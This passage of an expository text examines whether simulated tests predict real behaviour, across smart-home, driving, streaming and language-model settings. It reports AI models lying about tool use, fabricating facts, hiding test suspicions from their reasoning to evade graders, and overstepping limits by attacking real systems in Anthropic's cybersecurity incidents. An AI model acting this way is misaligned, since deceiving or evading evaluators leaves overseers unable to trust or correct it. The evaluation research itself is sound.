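*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence that a world model should meet before anyone relies on its verdicts. The highest level requires the developer to show that the verdicts hold in the real world. According to Zhan and colleagues, no one had implemented that level because real-world data was lacking. Their method, SimVerity, collects such data for agents that control a home, but they tested it on conventional simulators, not on a world model.

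Researchers ran the same commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home with ordinary smart lights, where a camera recorded whether each light was actually on or off. In the main comparison, a fixed plan issued 240 commands, and all of them passed in SimuHome under every definition of success the researchers used.

| What counts as success | Real failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
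| The state had changed when the command returned | 240 |
| The home's software reported the right state at the chosen moment | 20 |
| The camera showed the right state at the chosen moment | 42 |
| The light ended up in the right state | 0 |

The "chosen moment" was a set delay after the command, as short as 0.05 seconds. All 42 failures on camera followed a command to switch a light off and occurred at delays of 0.25 seconds or less, before the light had finished switching off. In an earlier pilot, the camera still showed the light on in all five "off" trials with a 0.1-second delay, although the home's software usually reported it as off.

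The false-clearance rate on camera is therefore 42/240, or 17.5%, but this figure partly depends on the delays the researchers chose. If they had checked every light after ten seconds, the rate would presumably have been zero. Timing also matters in simulators. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier SimuHome result in which waiting three seconds before grading raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44% to 62%.

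If a lamp turns off a quarter of a second late, it doesn't matter to someone leaving the house, but an agent that checks the lamp immediately may conclude that the command failed and send it again. Repeating "turn off" is harmless, but if the device has only a toggle command, the second command turns the lamp back on.

Some delays were much longer. When someone switched on a television directly, the home's software continued to list it as off. In the two cases with the clearest timing, this lasted roughly 160 seconds or more. A door sensor recorded 85 changes instead of 40 when the door was opened and closed 20 times. An agent that relied on these reports would act on false information, even if it had done well in a simulator with accurate sensors.

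The researchers also tested the camera. Before each session, they checked that lit and unlit lamps looked clearly different in its images, and they rejected sessions in which dusk or midday sun blurred the difference. Without this check, camera errors would have looked like failures of the home.

Unlike a fixed plan, a live agent picks its own actions, so it may act differently in the simulator and in the home, and the two verdicts then describe different events. One agent took matching actions in only 23 of 32 trials, acted differently in six and did nothing in three. The same agent program matched every time when it used another model and was run in another way. A second agent, which planned its steps in advance, also matched in all 32 trials, and the camera showed 12 failures among them.

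### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tested whether they could predict false clearances. They sorted 1,070 earlier comparisons into classes by the definition of success, the device path, and details such as whether the command was "on" or "off". If k of the n passes in a class had failed in the home, they estimated the risk for that class as

(k + ½)/(n + 1).

The added half keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when data are scarce. A class with no failures in 20 trials has an estimated risk of 2.4%, and one with five failures in five trials has an estimated risk of 92%. The researchers fixed these estimates before the final test so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

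In the final test, a door sensor switched on a lamp. The researchers had tried this path only in emulation, with virtual devices connected to the home's real software. The passes examined here came from that emulation, not from SimuHome. The table gives each method's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better.

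| Method | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use the device path and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Use a table of typical delays for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Use SimVerity's classes | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting the simulated pass was the worst method in both rounds. SimVerity's classes did better than the path and delay alone in all 11 sessions, but in the second round the simple table of delays did best in seven of the eight sessions. The researchers used curtains to control the light that day, and they suggest that memorising each device works best when conditions stay the same, while broader classes may work better when conditions change. Their explanation is a guess based on two rounds in one home. Six of the eight sessions in the second round produced identical results, so the eight together are weaker evidence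 than eight independent tests.

Zhan and colleagues compared SimuHome's results on 160 of the trials with those of a second simulator, S5-HES, which detected none of the failures that SimuHome had missed. The two simulators agreed on every trial that both could assess. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not assess the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false-clearance rate on camera from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials dropped out.

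In an office and a second home, by contrast, no simulated pass failed in a combined 200 trials, whether judged by the software's report or by the final state. The software there waited for each device to confirm a change before reporting it, which removed the main source of error. The cameras at both sites were too imprecise to measure fractions of a second, so these trials don't show whether lights were briefly still on. Zhan and colleagues tested only lights and a few other harmless devices, and they do not claim to know how common false clearances are in other homes. Even in the first home, the zero in the final row of results is compatible, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%.

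### Driving simulators that disagree

Driving simulators contradict each other more often. In the SimFusion experiments, reported in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three widely used simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG, so a team testing only in Udacity would have recorded a pass.

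They then searched for failures of three lane-keeping systems. On average, only 47% of the failures found in one simulator also occurred in the others. The share rose to 70% when the search ran each scenario in two simulators at once and favoured scenarios that failed in both.

Sorokin and colleagues treat a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a genuine defect. This is a sensible way to choose which failures to investigate first, but they did not run the scenarios on a real car, and a failure that appears in only one simulator may come from the one that models the relevant physics correctly. Relying on agreement is riskier still when a system passes in every simulator. The two smart-home simulators agreed perfectly and were wrong about the same lights because both left out the same delay. Agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the simulators make different mistakes, and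 a developer needs physical tests to find out whether they do.

Most driving studies don't report the safety outcomes needed to settle such questions. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies, of which 107 compared sensor data or what the car's software detected, and 96 compared driving behaviour, such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes. Twenty-six of those gave collision rates, and eight gave the share of tests that passed or how often a human had to take over. Just three studies covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes together.

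To link a simulator flaw to a changed verdict, a study must show that the flaw changes how the car drives and that this turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. A small timing error can change the verdict if it determines whether the car stops before a pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their data how many studies had shown both effects. They call for shared collections of matched simulated and physical tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail, with separate results for scenarios near the limit.

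### Adding the real parts one at a time

An experiment with a video game shows how researchers can trace a failure to its source. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained a program to play Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They used equipment costing less than $400, apart from the computers. The score is 0 for random play and 1 for an average human:

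(program's score − random score)/(human score − random score).

The program scored 11.6 in simulation, where it received perfect images directly from the game and the game paused until the program had chosen a move. When the researchers replaced those images with ones from a camera pointed at the screen, but kept the pauses, the score dropped to about 0.006, barely better than random. In the full physical set-up, the game no longer paused, and the program ran on a separate computer and sent its moves through an emulated keyboard, with each key press lasting 116 milliseconds. It scored about 0.02.

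The camera images were slightly blurred, distorted and dim, but a person could easily have played from them. Since the pauses were still in place, the images alone were enough to ruin the program's play. The full set-up cannot show how much harm the delays would have done, because the images had already removed almost all of the program's skill.

Zhou and colleagues also trained new programs from scratch under each physical condition. The new programs reached 0.65 with the camera and 0.49 in the full set-up, so the task was possible in both. Training took 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days in the full set-up, compared with 0.3 days in simulation.

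This is close to a worst case. The researchers trained one program for each condition on a single game, and they did not use domain randomisation, which varies the simulated images to prepare the program for a camera and might have made the loss much smaller. Still, nobody could have predicted the loss from the simulated score of 11.6 alone.

### Faithful enough for what?

Any single fidelity rating for SimuHome would be misleading. The simulator correctly predicted whether a light would end up off in every trial, but in more than a sixth of trials it was wrong about whether the light would be off when checked. Veo is useful for choosing between robot policies, but its predicted success rates are too low, so a factory that planned its staffing around them would hire too many people to help the robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which sets out how to build world models for testing robots, similarly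 evaluates a world model by whether it preserves the ranking, the predicted success and the risks seen in real trials, and does not accept convincing video as a substitute.

Developers improve simulators one part at a time, and improving one part does not fix errors in the others. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a car with accurately simulated sensors may still be driving among simulated people who react unrealistically. A simulator with enough detail in every part might serve every purpose, but detail takes computing time. A carmaker testing whether its software plans a sensible path around a parked van may therefore learn more from 100,000 simple runs than from 1,000 detailed ones, although the simple runs would not test whether the camera can see the van at dusk.

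For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who test automated vehicles, from nine companies in six countries. They said the fidelity a simulator needs depends on its purpose. A simulator may be good enough for testing planning and steering but unsuitable for testing what the car perceives, because shadows, reflections and the behaviour of real sensors are especially hard to reproduce. One engineer said that driving models can also behave differently after engineers compress and convert them for the car's own computer, so a test of the original model doesn't fully test the version in the car, however realistic the simulated scenery is.

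None of the nine people knew of an established way to decide when simulated scenarios are realistic enough, or when a vehicle is safe enough. They relied on requirements, test results and mileage, and partly on experience. Nine people cannot represent the whole industry, especially as the researchers found seven of them through existing contacts. They also described their work from memory, and their companies may have methods they did not mention.

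A developer can still test a narrower claim, such as "In 200 matched stops on a wet road, no simulated pass failed on the track." An engineer can check this more easily than "The simulated rain is realistic" because it specifies the requirement, the conditions and the error that matters. Even if the claim is true, the false-clearance rate for such stops could be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three.

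## Can a simulated release predict how a language model will behave with real users?

OpenAI forecasts how an unreleased language model will behave by having it answer recorded conversations with real users, a method called *deployment simulation*. The forecasts are usually close, but a few have been badly wrong, and for one release they were no better overall than assuming nothing would change.

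Unlike the bank's simulated customers, recorded conversations contain thieves and honest customers in their real proportions. Deployment simulation also avoids the main weakness of fixed replay, because the new model writes only one reply and no later part of the recording has to follow from it.

### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

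1. *Sample.* Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. *Answer.* Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. *Look for surprises.* Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
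4. *Forecast.* Write fixed instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and count the replies it flags for each kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 in 100,000, that is the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer told the bank's old agent that she had lost her card and moved house. The bank would delete the old agent's reply and everything after it, then let the new agent answer. If the new agent ordered a replacement card to be sent to the new address without checking her identity, the grader would count that as a failure.

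Williams and colleagues applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI models that reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for the conversations they left out.

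They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts, real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one.

### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation could be compared with difficult prompts only on harmful content, because no difficult prompts existed for other kinds of misbehaviour. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of at least that size.

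The simulation's lead over difficult prompts is less impressive than it first appears, because three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. No model failed on any prompt in that category, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Developers also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

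The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates.

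Typical errors were modest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
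|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If OpenAI had required a rate below 10 in 100,000, the forecast would have led it to clear a model that exceeded the limit.

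To compare the forecasts with the assumption of no change, Williams and colleagues measured how surprising each forecast made the real result. If a forecast gives a rate of p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N,

and lower is better. The forecasts scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, so the study found no overall advantage. They had smaller errors for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Assuming no change works well when little changes.

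Leaving out a single kind of misbehaviour can change that comparison of averages. The forecasts would have had the better average score if fabricated facts were left out, but would have been much further behind if lying about tools were left out. OpenAI also describes its grader for fabricated facts as less precise than others. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method has no advantage, but it gives a developer no good reason to think it has one.

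Only the first of two sets of forecasts was made before GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues registered it on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The figures above come from the April forecasts. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat them at first (p = 0.006), but the advantage shrank (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the prompts look worse.

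The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, and it was retrospective. The search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. A search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude from this that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Their conclusion assumes that the search finds every new kind that appears at least ten times, but calculator hacking is little evidence for this because it is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

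### The environment or the conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by also having GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded conversations. If the simulated service were perfect, the rate of misbehaviour in these answers would match the real rate, apart from chance. The full error is then a product of two parts:

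real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast).

Suppose the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations is 20, and the real rate is 15. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, but simulating the service raised the rate by a third. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5.

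Most of the largest errors came from the simulated service. If the simulation of the service had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service. They have since corrected this. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the four models were released within about seven months of one another, and a larger increase in ability might change the conversations more.

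The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. Recent recordings may therefore give better forecasts, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this time, which could explain some of the variation.

A developer can measure the simulator's error before release by having the old model answer its own past conversations again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports median errors for GPT-5.5 of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. OpenAI then compared simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both models equally would cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from roughly 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. However,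 it used a significance threshold that one in ten unchanged rates would pass by chance, and did not correct for testing many rates at once.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it later changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. A developer who wants to check forecasts after release has to keep the old software and graders working until then.

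### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

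*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.65, across five models, between the rates of misbehaviour estimated from WildChat and the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll say WildChat doesn't predict the real rates better because its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, about two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% are just a greeting. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. An outside auditor could use WildChat to find out whether a new model gives more hateful answers, but not to judge how it will behave as a coding agent.

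### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. OpenAI could connect the unreleased model to its live systems, but the model might then cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' replies, as in ToolEmu, and gave it four aids:

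- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the tool simulator can run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and replies;
- access to network services that lets it read information but change nothing.

The second aid makes the test partly an emulation, because real software produces some of the results.

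The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%. Both the judge and the models under test had changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that the tool simulator got worse.

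Simulated replies that pass as real are realistic, but not necessarily correct. Matching rates of misbehaviour are better evidence of fidelity. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own recorded coding sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved as often as it had in reality, within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used GPT-5.6 Sol.

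### Tests that look like tests

A language model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. This *evaluation awareness* is a problem of fidelity, because the fidelity of a behavioural test depends partly on whether the surroundings reveal that it is a test.

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by asking it to label records of its own work. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or doing homework. The figure for simulated conversations was similar, at 5.1%. This is expected because most of what GPT-5.2 read in them was a recording of a real conversation, and it is why the simulations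 use recordings.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 62–76% of runs in tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

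Later results with coding agents were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But in 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

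Astra may therefore have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. OpenAI checked this by looking only at tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check works only if models write down their suspicions. According to the same system card, Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. The graders also rely on that reasoning, so a model that left out its suspicions and intentions could lower its measured rates of test awareness and misbehaviour without behaving any better.

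Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty when it tested Astra. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

### Clues from the task and from the environment

Better simulation can remove only some of the clues that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool reply, from clues in the task. A request to weaken another model's safety training would seem suspicious even on a real company's computers.

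To separate the two, the researchers took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and recreated the same ordinary tasks in a simulation. A language model played the user and wrote the tools' replies. The researchers then showed Claude models a real and a simulated session and asked which was the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated task instead offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could usually identify the test, often because the situation was so sensitive.

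Some of this suspicion may not harm the test. If a real request of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in deployment. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking tool reply does make the test less representative, because the model would not meet such a reply in real use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they note that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

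*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to remove more of the clues that a session is simulated. Before each step of a simulated test, the method drafts four versions of the next message or tool reply. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the simulator revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The table shows how often the tested model rated the simulated session as more realistic than a real one. A score of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

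| Model under test | Ordinary simulation | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method at least doubled the score for three of the four models, but all four could still usually detect the test. In a separate experiment with coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran each model inside the real software that connects it to a user's files and commands. This raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Combining the two methods gave every model its best score.

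Sensitive tasks don't explain all of the remaining gap. When the researchers recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions, neither method alone brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. The older models that Souly and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on a similar comparison. Newer models may be better at noticing flaws in a simulation, but the studies also used different software and prompts.

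More realistic tests were also less focused. Real users seldom put a model under the kind of pressure that provokes misbehaviour, so the more realistic sessions drifted from what the testers had set out to examine. With GPT-5.5, the score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Longer tests with several attempts, which used a similar amount of computing, found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. Developers may therefore prefer the longer tests for finding failures, and the realistic ones if they suspect that the model behaves better when it is being tested.

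### When a model treats real systems as simulated

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

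Anthropic first concluded that the models acted as they did because they believed the systems were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning the models from selected points in the incidents with altered evidence. It then judged that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real, in a way that favoured continuing the task. One model carried on when the researchers made this evidence clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack the company.

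A model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it would behave better outside one. Testers who discard every run in which the model mentions a simulation may therefore miss real warnings. Counting every such run as a warning could also be wrong, since some models may cause harm only when they correctly recognise that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra took harmful actions in simulated tests while often considering that its surroundings might be fake, and the UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether it would also do so in real use.

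Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and none had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests, and its newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the worst of the earlier ones. But the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

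### What recorded conversations leave out

The most obvious weakness of a simulated release is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The bank's limit of 1 wrongly sent card in 100,000 requests is just frequent enough to measure, but a sample of 700,000 would contain only about seven such failures, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a third. Importance sampling would help only with dangers that appear in the recordings.

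Old conversations also reveal little about new abilities. If the bank's previous agent couldn't change a customer's address, few thieves will have tried to get it to, and the recordings won't show what happens when the new agent can. People may also change how they use a system once they learn what it can do.

Failures that build up over a long exchange are harder to catch because the new model writes only one reply. If a thief made 40 attempts in a recorded conversation, the new agent might answer the 40th, but it would be following the old agent's 39 refusals, so the test would miss any small concessions the new agent might have made earlier. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but that result concerns average rates in ordinary chats, many of which are short. For conversations about mental health, emotional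 dependence and self-harm, OpenAI runs separate tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over many turns. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't show how often real conversations go wrong.

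## What if the system or its surroundings change after the test?

A test result describes one version of a system in one set of surroundings. After release, the developer may update the system, the system may learn, and people may behave differently because of it. Even a recording of real use can mislead, because the old system caused some of what was recorded.

Video streaming shows how this happens. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several quality levels. A controller picks the level for the next chunk. Higher quality needs more data, and if a chunk arrives too late, the video stalls. Developers often test a new controller by replaying a *trace*, a record of the download speeds that viewers got with an earlier controller.

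Those speeds depend partly on what the earlier controller requested. Suppose a connection can carry 10 megabits per second, but each download loses a tenth of a second getting up to speed. A 1-megabit chunk takes 0.2 seconds, so the trace shows a speed of 5 megabits per second. A 9-megabit chunk would have taken one second, or 9 megabits per second. If a developer replays the trace with a controller that picks the larger chunk, the simulator will divide 9 by 5 and predict a download time of 1.8 seconds. If the viewer has 1.5 seconds of video left to play, the simulator will report a stall that would not have happened, which makes the new controller look worse than it is.

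### The Puffer trial

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested controllers on real viewers. They built Puffer, a free website that streams six American television channels, and randomly assigned a controller to each session without telling the viewer which one. Their main comparison covered 13.1 years of viewing over about eight months of 2019.

| Controller | How it picks the quality | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) | Change between chunks (decibels) |
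|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | A simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| RobustMPC-HM | A variant of MPC-HM designed to be more robust | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |
| Pensieve | A neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a neural network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |

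Picture quality should be high and the other two measures low. MPC-HM, RobustMPC-HM and Pensieve had done well in earlier simulations or emulations, but none beat the simple rule on both stalls and picture quality. Fugu did, and on these averages it dominates every controller except RobustMPC-HM, which stalled slightly less but had the worst picture quality.

Some of the gaps between controllers could be due to chance. Only 4% of streams stalled, so even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the margin of error on time stalled was between 13% and 21% of the average. The difference between BBA and Pensieve is about 11%, which is smaller than that margin. Earlier studies claimed improvements of 3% to 25% from traces or from live tests that lasted hours or days. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably tell apart two controllers whose true performance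 differs by 15%.

Fugu's neural network doesn't choose the quality. It predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, as a set of probabilities, and an ordinary planning program uses these predictions to choose the next five chunks. The planner maximises a weighted sum:

picture quality − change in quality − 100 × seconds stalled.

When the researchers replaced the probabilities with a single best guess, the share of time stalled was five times as high.

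To find out how much the training data mattered, a copy of Fugu was trained in an emulator that replayed public records of broadband speeds. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than the original and worse than every other controller. The copy and the original had the same design, so the poor performance must have come from what the copy learned in the emulator.

The researchers retrained Pensieve on more representative traces, taken from Puffer itself, and ran it for a month. It improved but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. This may be partly because Pensieve aimed for a high data rate, while the other controllers could see the picture quality of each chunk. A gap would also be expected if the traces still contained the effects of other controllers' choices.

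Training in emulation can work, despite the Puffer result. Yan also reports, in a thesis, that Indigo, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data, performed well on the real internet after training in emulation. It learned by imitating expert controllers that the researchers had created there.

### Removing the old controller's influence

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) used more than ten months of Puffer's data to correct the traces. Viewers whom Puffer had randomly assigned to BBA and to another controller, BOLA2, should have had similar connections on average, but the two groups recorded different download speeds. The controllers must have caused the difference, so CausalSim can use it to estimate their effect.

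In the simplest version of the method, the recorded speed is a × u, where u is the hidden condition of the connection and a depends on the chosen quality. Suppose one randomly assigned group always downloads small chunks and averages 4 megabits per second, while the other always downloads large chunks and averages 6. Random assignment gives both groups the same average u, so a must be 1.5 times as large for large chunks. If a small chunk downloaded at 3 megabits per second, a large one at the same moment would have downloaded at 4.5.

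Real controllers vary their choices and real connections are more complicated, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden condition from the recorded speed and the chosen quality. The second is trained to identify which controller made the recording from this estimate. If it can, the estimate still reflects the controller's choices, so training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance. The third predicts what would have happened under the same hidden condition with a different choice.

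Alomar and colleagues tested this by leaving out one controller's data and predicting its results from the rest. CausalSim's predictions of time stalled were wrong by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained without the correction. However, CausalSim ranked two similar controllers in the wrong order, and it had little advantage when the old and new controllers made similar choices.

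The researchers then used CausalSim to tune BOLA1, an older rule-based controller that had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer. In two days they tried more than 150 versions of the two controllers, far more than Puffer could have tested on viewers. Ordinary replay predicted that the BOLA1 version they chose would stall 34% more than BBA, but CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version. When Puffer ran the new version on real viewers with slow connections, BBA stalled 43% more than it did.

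That is a striking success, but it involved only one version. Puffer's viewers had also changed since the recording, so the researchers could compare the two controllers but could not check whether the predicted stall rates were accurate.

CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial, and it assumes that the hidden conditions would have been the same under any controller. The assumption is reasonable for streaming, because a viewer's picture quality doesn't alter the cable to her house. It fails for software that routes data through a network, because a new route has different conditions. It would also fail for the bank's card agent if thieves told one another which checks were easy to pass.

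### When users respond to the system

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of systems that change the data they depend on. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges her more interest, for example, the extra cost makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the system's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using them. The developer wants the θ with the lowest

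E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ),

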